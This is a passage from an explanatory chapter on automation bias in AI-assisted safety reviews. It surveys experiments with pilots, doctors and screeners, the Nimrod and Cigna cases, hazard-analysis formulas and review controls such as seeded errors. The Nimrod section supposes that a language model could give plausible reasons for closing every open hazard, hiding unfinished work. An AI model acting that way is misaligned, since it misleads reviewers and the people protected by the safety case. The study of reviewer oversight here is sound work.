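An engineer who approves a 200-row hazard table in eleven minutes hasn't examined it. Laziness may explain some of these approvals, but it can't explain all of them, because in experiments since the 1990s, people who were trying to do well and knew the machine could be wrong still accepted its mistakes.

### Following wrong advice and missing what the machine did not flag

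Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. A reviewer of the uprate would make this error by accepting a draft that wrongly approves the eight-hour figure.

An error of omission means missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose the software lists forty concerns about the application, none about the flooded road. The reviewer deals with all forty, feels the job is done, and never thinks about the road.

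Errors of omission are probably more dangerous than errors of commission in a safety review, because there is no wrong statement on the page to disagree with. Recent work has also studied them less. Researchers can easily plant a wrong answer and count who accepts it, so most trials with language models measure commission.

### Early experiments with students and pilots

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events, and knew that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

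The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted. On average, students followed 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84 for the others. An organisation that measured only average performance would have called the aid a success and missed the new errors.

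Professional pilots made the same kinds of error in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Some pilots in this research programme had said beforehand that they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but they shut one down in the simulator anyway, according to Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026). When pilots described their decisions afterwards, they also tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer could likewise misremember the evidence and honestly write that it supported the machine's conclusion.

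The researchers had told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. When Mosier and colleagues looked back at the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. That is weaker evidence, since conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

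In 2000 the same group published an experiment in which imposed accountability did work. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Making students answer for other things, such as how well they tracked the target, did not help in the same way. An engineer whose manager asks only whether the review is on schedule is in much the same position as the students who answered for these other things.

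Adding a colleague didn't help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared 48 two-person crews with 48 people working alone, and the crews were just as likely to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. Teaching people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

### Why careful people stop checking

Trusting a tool that is usually right is sensible, which makes the habit of approving its conclusions unchecked hard to break. Suppose a review tool is wrong in one conclusion out of fifty, and a proper check takes two hours. A reviewer who checks everything will work an average of 100 hours to find each mistake. In most weeks they will find nothing, and a colleague who skipped the checks will have the same results in less time. A more accurate tool makes the habit even harder to break, because at one mistake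 in 500 the reviewer works an average of 1,000 hours to find each one.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) tested what happens when a tool with a perfect record makes its first mistake. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and diagnose its faults. Three groups of 14 had an aid that suggested a diagnosis. The researchers warned these groups that the aid was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

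In the main experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Eighteen of the 42 students who had the aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students who worked without the aid found the right cause.

Some of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis hadn't checked it, but 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Those 11 would have looked diligent in an edit history, but they spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the mistake.

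Anchoring makes it harder for even someone who examines the evidence to form an independent view. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts did this alone, then again at least two weeks later when shown an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did.

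Researchers often measure this influence as the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. For example, a reviewer might privately estimate 8.9 hours for the hoses when the machine's draft gives 8. The plant fails if the figure is above 8.5 hours, so the reviewer would fail it on their own estimate. If they give the draft a weight of one half, their estimate drops to 8.45 hours and the plant passes.

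Moving halfway can be rational, because the average of two equally good estimates with independent errors is usually better than either. It is a mistake if the machine's eight-hour estimate comes from the same six drills the reviewer has already considered, because the reviewer then counts the same evidence twice.

People also check less when checking takes more effort. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but 91% for the hardest. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Review software often creates the same problem by letting reviewers accept a finding with one click but requiring them to write a paragraph to reject it.

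In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists abandoned correct estimates for wrong ones in about 7% of cases. A time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting mistakes larger, because pathologists in a hurry moved further towards the AI's number. Earlier studies found conflicting results on whether time pressure increases reliance on automation.

Finally, people check less when they think somebody else is responsible. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. People working on a power uprate have many more others to rely on. The licensing engineer knows that a checker will read the calculation, the checker knows that the NRC will review it, and each of the NRC's 17 branches knows that 16 others have the same application. The software gives them all one more reason to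 assume that somebody has checked the hose time.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors have taken part in more of these experiments than any other profession. In a trial that Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023, clinicians in 13 American states read about hospital patients and diagnosed them. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points.

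Adding explanations to the biased AI's output hardly helped. Accuracy was 9.1 points below the level without AI, compared with 11.3 points below when there were no explanations, and that difference could have been chance. Explanations may even make people less careful. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right.

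The largest effect comes from another study of 2023, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct. Of the next 40, twelve were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologist's experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
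|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, also found that residents with more radiology training were less susceptible, though it included only about 20 of them.

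These systems classified images or gave a diagnosis, but a language model can also write several fluent paragraphs supporting a wrong answer. Qazi and colleagues tested this in Pakistan in 2025, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o or ignore it. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

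Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, averaged over six cases. If the whole gap came from the three cases where the flawed advice contained errors, it would average about 28 points on those three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger still.

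Only part of this gap is automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none. A doctor who spotted every planted error and worked alone would still have lacked the help the others got. The mammogram figures have the same problem. Trials that also measure how people do without any advice are better evidence of harm.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 questions each, then showed them a language model's answers with the sources it cited. The doctors rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

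With these figures, the tool would do more harm than good if each new mistake were more than about five times as harmful as each mistake it corrected. That could easily happen in a safety review if the tool mostly corrected harmless paperwork errors but occasionally led an engineer to drop a serious objection.

The citations strongly influenced whether doctors kept their own answers. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one source supported the model's answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

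The researchers didn't randomize which citations would look convincing, so some doctors may have changed their minds first and then rated the source more favorably. But the result fits the hose dispute closely, because a draft that accurately cites all six drills looks well supported.

The models in these two trials, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, are much less capable than current ones. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to spot, and reviewers will have more reason to trust the tool. Wrong advice from newer models is still a concern. In June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a trial with errors planted in ChatGPT-5.1's advice. Doctors who also saw accuracy ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't.

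Specialists may also approve human conclusions they have not examined. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received advice written entirely by people, though the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it had.

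### The missing trial with engineers

No published trial seems to have measured how many practising engineers accept wrong output from a language model. The closest study is by Manzey and colleagues, but its participants were engineering students diagnosing faults in a simulator under time pressure, with an aid that used no language model.

Recent papers on engineering mostly call for such a trial. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists twelve ways engineers might rely too much on AI that writes and runs software tests, such as accepting its summary without looking at the tests it skipped. Enoiu presents no data and leaves experiments to future work. *DUCTILE* (2026) tested an AI agent on real engineering analysis with two engineers, and says that the behaviour of two people can't represent that of a whole profession.

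In a survey, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most software engineers said they wouldn't deploy AI-written code without reviewing it. That is mildly reassuring, but their answers may not predict what they would do, since the pilots who shut down the engine also said, presumably sincerely, that they wouldn't.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely leaked and reached a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades, and the aircraft's recent safety case should have revealed it.

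BAE Systems had prepared that safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but had given the ministry the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's project team accepted the safety case, and QinetiQ supported the acceptance without having read BAE Systems' reports.

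Haddon-Cave blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believed that had little reason to expect more from the safety case than a document to file. No AI was involved, and nobody had to decide within seconds.

The Nimrod case shows that qualified people can approve a safety argument without reading it, even when a person wrote it and they have years to read it. An AI tool adds a risk because it can remove the visible signs of unfinished work. A reader who opened the Nimrod reports could have seen that hazards were still open. A language model told to complete the table could have given a plausible reason for closing every one of them.

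### Cigna's batch denials

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a program called PXDX at Cigna, a large American health insurer. The program checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for the diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to a company doctor for denial. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

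According to company records ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple sorting tool that used no AI, that it helped pay doctors faster for common and fairly inexpensive procedures, and that the review took place after treatment, so nobody went without care. Patients could still be billed for that treatment.

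Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims but let others go ahead, including the claim that the company had broken the terms of its own health plans by not having a doctor properly decide what was medically necessary. The ruling didn't settle whether the accusations were true.

ProPublica's figures don't show how many of the denials were wrong, and a mismatch between a diagnosis and a test may be a good reason not to pay. But a doctor can't exercise medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures added nothing to the program's answer.

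This problem differs from the one in the experiments, where the dermatologists read the model's answer and some believed it. If the reports about Cigna are accurate, its doctors did not need to believe the conclusions they approved, because the company had made approving batches their job. Training them to recognise automation bias would have made no difference without more time and fewer claims.

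### Overruling a machine that is right

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In 171 cases in Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right. The doctors failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of these cases, or 36%. The rate was 23% when they thought a source supported the model's answer and 66% when they thought none did.

Breast screening provides evidence from ordinary clinical work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide together whether to call the woman back for more tests. This form of arbitration happens often enough for researchers to count the results.

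ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm with about 55,000 women, added an AI system as a third reader. Its researchers later compared what happened to women flagged only by the AI with what happened to women flagged only by one radiologist.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of flagged women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | about 5% | about 22% |
| Only one radiologist | about 14% | about 3% |

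The radiologists in the discussion were about three times as likely to act on a flag from a colleague as on one from the AI, although the AI's flags deserved at least as much attention. They found about ten cancers in every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, compared with about five in every 1,000 flagged only by one radiologist.

This doesn't prove that the panel dismissed cancers the AI had found. The radiologists may have picked out nearly all the real ones, which would explain why so many of the women they recalled had cancer. To find out, researchers need to follow the women the panel did not recall and count the cancers that appear later.

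In a German study called PRAIM, software prompted radiologists to look again if they marked a mammogram as normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious. This happened 3,959 times. The radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of those women. Without the second look, the radiologists might have missed many of those cancers. These counts alone don't show how many cancers were among the 2,882 alerts the radiologists rejected.

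Radiologists have reason to be sceptical, because nearly all of the mammograms that only the AI flags show nothing harmful, and the software can't explain its flags when the radiologists discuss them. Engineers who use a review tool tuned to over-report will be in the same position. After dismissing a few hundred false alarms about missing references, a reviewer may dismiss the finding about the road to the hose store just as quickly.

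How often a review team disagrees with its software is therefore not enough to judge the team. A team that rejects 30% of the software's findings could be catching mistakes or dismissing its best findings, so judging the team requires checking which of the rejected findings were right.

### How far this applies to reviews that last months

Most of these experiments lasted an afternoon, while an NRC power uprate review can take most of a year. Stein, who works at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, argues that slow review has advantages. Reviewers have time to think and ask for more evidence, several groups read the same application, and they have to give reasons in writing.

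Stein also thinks that slow review has dangers that short experiments can't measure. Reviewers may get used to a reliable tool over months or years and lose the ability to do the work without it. This is plausible, but the evidence for it comes mostly from other kinds of work, and Stein says direct evidence from nuclear regulation is still scarce.

The extra time also helps only with the questions that reviewers spend it on. An eleven-month review can still spend ten seconds on the hose time. The Nimrod safety case took years, and it is the best evidence here that a slow process involving several organisations and many documents doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them.

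The experiments may exaggerate the problem, partly because volunteers have little at stake when they judge invented patients. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts do tasks that resembled their real work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in studies of that kind. The trials by Qazi and Chanda and their colleagues have since found clear effects among qualified doctors, but they used written questions rather than real patients.

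A trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, was more encouraging. Specialists saw some patients with help from a chatbot, and their notes on these patients were barely distinguishable statistically from their notes on others. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the doctors weren't just copying the chatbot. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught the chatbot's mistakes, because the researchers didn't deliberately introduce any.

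The experiments probably also make the problem look smaller than it is because wrong suggestions were so common, at 12 in 40 for the radiologists and three in six for Qazi's doctors. A participant who notices one mistake will start looking for more. A reviewer whose tool has been right for eight months has had no such warning, and people tend to be worse at spotting things they rarely see.

Studies of document work are more relevant to engineering than studies of cockpits, but there are few of them. At the New York hospital group NYU Langone, residents worked with AI-written summaries for some of 100 hospital admissions. They edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of doctors' summaries, but senior doctors who read the edited versions found more mistakes in the AI-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A junior engineer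 who tidies up a machine's draft and passes it on is doing much the same thing, although in this case the senior doctors did catch the mistakes.

Scientific peer review is also slow and technical, and its reviewers are experts. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied a machine learning conference that received more than 24,000 papers. The organisers let some reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish their own writing, and banned others from using them at all. The rule had almost no effect on scores or on which papers were accepted. But even the looser rule barred reviewers from asking a model to judge a paper, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a model gives its verdict first.

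In a survey after that study, 22.5% of the reviewers who were completely banned from using language models admitted to using one anyway. An organisation can't assume that its specialists form their own opinions first just because a procedure tells them to.

Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. Because reviewers miss a lot even without AI, an AI-assisted safety review should be compared with what the same people would have found alone. Nobody has measured that for engineering reviews either.

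The experiments justify expecting some automation bias among engineers, since it has appeared in students, pilots, radiologists and dermatologists, and an engineering degree seems unlikely to prevent it. They don't establish how much to expect, so using the pathologists' 7% or the 14 points from Qazi's trial as the rate for reactor reviewers would be a guess.

Reviewers also get less feedback than doctors. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may find out within days, when the patient doesn't get better, and will trust the tool a little less next time. A reviewer who accepts the wrong hose time will find out only if there is a severe flood, and until then each unexamined approval will look like another case where the software was right.

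## Review designs that keep the specialist's judgement independent

When a team uses AI for hazard analysis, the AI usually writes a draft and a specialist checks it. Siddique argues that the same tool can improve an analysis or damage it, depending on who works first and who sees what, and uses formulas to compare four arrangements. The formulas show what each arrangement depends on, although some of the numbers fail when checked.

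### Four ways to divide the work

The formulas estimate what share of a system's real hazards the whole process will find. In Siddique's example, a specialist working alone would find 85% of them (*h* = 0.85) and the machine alone would find 65% (*m* = 0.65).

In the machine-first arrangement, the specialist reads the machine's list before looking for hazards. The formula assumes that the specialist keeps every real hazard on the list, so the process finds at least 65%. Four things then make it harder to find the rest:

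- The list shapes how the specialist sees the system, which puts a fifth of the possible hazards out of mind (0.8).
- Checking the list takes most of the effort and leaves 30% for looking beyond it (0.3).
- The specialist loses confidence in hazards that the machine didn't list, and drops three in ten of them (0.7).
- Managers see how fast the draft appeared and cut the analysis from 40 hours to 24 (0.6).

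Multiplied together, these come to about 0.10. The specialist keeps only a tenth of their usual ability to find what the machine missed. With *s* for that fraction, the result is:

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *h* = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

In the independent arrangement, several specialists and the machine analyse the system without seeing one another's work, and a lead analyst reconciles the lists. The formula allows for blind spots that everyone shares. It has *n* specialists (three here), a probability *r* that their errors are linked (0.3), and a probability *b* that they then all miss the hazard (0.4):

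1 − *r* × *b* − (1 − *r*) × (1 − *h*)ⁿ × (1 − *m*) = 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 ≈ 0.88

A team can also confine the machine to clerical tasks such as formatting, filling in templates and cross-referencing standards. The risk is that a clerical task turns out to contain a safety judgement. Siddique gives this a probability *e* of 0.03 and assumes that it would affect half the hazards (*d* = 0.5):

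*h* × (1 − *e* × *d*) = 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) ≈ 0.84

In the human-first arrangement, the specialist finishes an analysis and then asks the machine what is missing. The specialist accepts 70% of the machine's valid additions (*a* = 0.7). Seeing the specialist's work also makes the machine 30% less likely to think of something new (*v* = 0.3):

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × (1 − *v*) × *m* = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90

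Using the machine before the specialist makes the analysis 17 points worse than the specialist's own work, while using the same machine after the specialist makes it 5 points better.

### Checking Siddique's numbers

Siddique chose these values as plausible illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The choice matters a great deal because the machine-first formula can give anything from 0.65 to 0.95, depending on *s*. Machine-first review beats the specialist working alone when *s* is above about 0.67, meaning that specialists keep more than two thirds of their ability to find what the machine missed. Siddique's value for *s* is far lower, at 0.10, but it is the product of four guesses.

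The paper also contains a mistake that could mislead a buyer. It gives 0.74 as the share of hazards a machine must find before machine-first review is as good as an unaided specialist. The paper's own formula gives a higher figure:

*h* × (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s* × *h*) = 0.85 × 0.90 ÷ 0.915 ≈ 0.84

With a machine that finds 74% of the hazards, the process would find about 76%, which is well short of the specialist's 85%.

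The 0.88 for independent work is the result for three specialists and a machine, but it is compared with the result for one specialist. For one specialist and the machine, the same formula gives 0.84, slightly less than that specialist would find alone. That can't be right, since adding the machine's findings can't shorten the list. The formula adds the shared blind spots to the specialist's ordinary misses, so it gives a lone specialist only 0.775. If the specialist's 15% of misses already includes the shared ones, one specialist and the machine would find about 0.87.

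Three specialists would score 0.878 on Siddique's formula without the machine and 0.879 with it. The example is therefore a good argument for hiring two more specialists, but it provides very little evidence about AI.

Much of human-first review's lead over machine-first review comes from leaving time pressure out of its formula, though Siddique writes that time pressure affects human-first review too. If managers cut the specialist's time by 15%, the figure Siddique suggests for independent work, the result falls from 0.90 to 0.81. With a 40% cut, as in the machine-first example, the result falls to 0.67, which is no better than machine-first review.

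The ranking also changes once the machine finds more than about 91% of the hazards. Machine-first review then does better, because a human-first specialist still rejects three in ten of the machine's good suggestions. At 95%, machine-first review scores 0.95 and human-first 0.92. None of the formulas includes false hazards, which can take up much of a specialist's time.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

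In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. They randomly assigned some doctors to see the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, and others to answer first, then see the AI's view and revise if they wished.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
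| Doctors who answered first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI's output first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. This seems to count against the idea that people should always decide first.

The trial's result is less of a problem for Siddique's model than it seems. With 0.75 for the doctors and 0.87 for the machine, and the other values unchanged, the model's formulas give 0.88 for machine-first and 0.86 for human-first. The comparison is loose, because a score on a marking scheme is not a share of hazards found. But both the model and the trial suggest that having the human go first helps less when the machine is the better diagnostician. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show which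 order protects people better when the advice is badly wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which making people decide first reduced their reliance on bad advice.

Everett and colleagues also found that the doctors' answers sometimes influenced the AI's analysis, even though the researchers had told it to ignore them. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first.

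An easy solution to that problem is to run the software in a separate session that never contains the specialist's answer. Neither the specialist nor the software then has access to the other's work until both have finished. For the hose time, the reviewer would write down 8.9 hours and the software would produce its 8 hours from the same file before anyone compared them. The two figures fall on opposite sides of the 8.5-hour limit, so the reviewer would have to justify any change of mind with evidence beyond the software's draft.

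Writing an answer down can also make people stubborn. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions before seeing an AI's prediction. When the two disagreed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%, after allowing for whether the AI was right. One more point of confidence would therefore lower an even chance of switching to about 37%. A specialist should record both the estimate and what would change it.

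A first assessment is worth recording even if it doesn't improve the decision. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether a person relied on an AI if the two agreed from the start. Without a record of the first assessment, a manager can't even tell whether they agreed from the start, only that the reviewer and the software both gave eight hours.

### Stein's controls for nuclear review

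Stein proposes a set of controls for nuclear regulators that use AI. The most important requires a qualified reviewer to form a first assessment before seeing the AI's output. Stein would apply it only to safety-significant findings, where the consequences of an undetected error would justify the extra work. It would cover the hose time but not a missing page number.

The software should also link each finding to the requirement, document or fact behind it, and show its assumptions and how close the result is to a limit. For the uprate, a draft with only "eight hours, acceptable" is much less useful than one that gives the limit of eight and a half hours and links to the six dated drill logs, so the reviewer can look up the weather on those days.

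Links like these can speed up compliance checks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) presents a tool that checks debt cases against legal requirements and highlights the relevant lines in the court papers. In a trial, law students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than students who didn't, with the biggest gains on requirements that needed a long search through documents. Court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on each of these cases, so the tool could help them. But the requirements had fairly clear answers, unlike disputed assumptions.

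Citations can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as they did for the dermatologists. One promising remedy is to show people the evidence but hide the AI's verdict. Jain and colleagues tested nine ways of helping people check whether AI-written sentences were accurate. On the sentences where the checking AI was least confident, people without help were right 71.3% of the time when that AI was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Showing them only search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and left it roughly unchanged, at 64.0%, when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

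Stein also wants a named person to answer for each judgement, so that nobody can assume a colleague has checked it. This control takes almost no effort to add, but it works only if the named person has time to do the review. Cigna's denials had doctors' names on them, but that did not ensure the doctors reviewed the cases properly.

Reviewers should also do some work without AI regularly, to keep up the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Jain and colleagues' later results give this some support. With practice, people working alone improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. By then the evidence display no longer helped them, and they did worse than with no help when they also saw the AI's verdict and confidence. An organisation that tested its software on new staff could therefore choose a display that worsens the performance of experienced staff.

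Finally, Stein would track how reviewers behave, including how often they accept or change the machine's findings, how thoroughly they check them, and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. The controls are sensible, and most draw on evidence from aviation and medicine, but nobody has yet tested the whole set in a nuclear review.

### What acceptance rates and seeded errors reveal

The acceptance rate is the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the least informative. Suppose the machine makes 100 findings and 95 are right.

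| Reviewer | Findings accepted | Wrong findings caught | Right findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Rubber-stamper | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects five at random | 95 | 0.25 on average | 4.75 on average |

A perfect reviewer and one who accepts everything differ by only five accepted findings in a hundred, and a reviewer who rejects five at random has the same acceptance rate as the perfect one. If a manager sets a target of 95% acceptance, reviewers will reject an occasional finding to meet it. A rising acceptance rate is also ambiguous, since reviewers may have become careless or the software may have improved.

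Seeded errors are better because the organisation knows the right answer. Airports have used them for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how the X-ray system adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to pictures of passengers' bags. This shows screeners threats more often, gives them feedback and measures how many they find. After detecting a false image, the screener checks the bag again without it, in case the bag also contains a real weapon.

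In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who found more of the false threats also found more of the real ones that testers tried to smuggle through, which is good evidence that seeded errors measure something useful. But screeners scored higher on the false images than in the smuggling tests, so a screener who finds 90% of the false images will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons.

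It takes many tests to measure one screener reliably. Buser and colleagues used a scale on which 0.7 means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is luck. Reaching 0.7 took between 93 and 189 tests per screener, depending on the half-year. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 before a score affects anyone's job, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 tests. The number of tests needed rose over time because most screeners were getting close to full marks, which made them harder to tell apart.

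An engineering reviewer might see 20 seeded errors in a year. If they catch 12, the best estimate of their detection rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 39% to 78%. A colleague who catches 15 may be no better. Such results are too uncertain to justify disciplining a reviewer or reassuring the public. If a team of ten catches 120 out of 200, the interval is narrower, about 53% to 67%, provided that the errors are similarly hard and one reviewer's misses don't affect another's.

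Seeded errors must also resemble the mistakes that matter. Wrong units and missing references are easy to seed, but a reviewer could catch them all without questioning an assumption. A better seeded error would be a finding that cites real drills for a claim they don't support. Whoever plants the errors should keep a sealed list and remove every one before approval, because any left in would make the real safety case wrong.

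Seeding might also keep reviewers alert. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes lower detection when 2% of bags contain a target than when half do. But Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found that extra targets mostly made people more willing to report one. Volunteers with the same total workload searched simulated scans either in pairs or alone with many seeded targets added. Seeding increased both correct detections and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to distinguish scans with targets from those without. Chen and Howe also describe an experiment in which frequent water bottles didn't help people find rare guns, while frequent tools did help them find rare tools. Seeded typing mistakes are therefore unlikely to help anyone spot a bad hose time.

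### When the machine is the better judge

All these designs protect the specialist's judgement, which is worth doing only if that judgement improves the results. A specialist who overrules a more accurate machine usually makes the results worse, and there is a lot of evidence that this happens.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises. People with AI did better than people alone, but worse on average than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The team beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was stronger, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives a typical case, in which people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and *Confirmation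 bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 show no overall loss or gain.

Newer experiments had similar results. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether other people were lying, with help from a model that was right 90% of the time. The participants were right 76% of the time, even though the researchers had told them how accurate and how confident the model was. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and the AI had been right in about two thirds of those. Accepting the AI's answer every time would have raised their accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

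Most of these people were not specialists, but the doctors in Everett and colleagues' trial were, and they didn't beat the AI alone in either order. Accepting a very accurate machine's answers unchecked can therefore produce better results than reviewing them conscientiously, which is a serious challenge to giving a specialist the last word.

Some mistakes in a safety review are much worse than others, so accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. Suppose the machine makes 100 findings, all correct except five that wrongly approve something dangerous. A specialist corrects three of the five but also reverses six correct findings, so the number of mistakes rises from five to eight. Suppose also that a dangerous approval counts as 10 units of harm and unnecessary safety equipment counts as 1. If all six reversals add unnecessary equipment, the total harm falls from 50 to 26. If they dismiss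 real dangers, it rises to 80.

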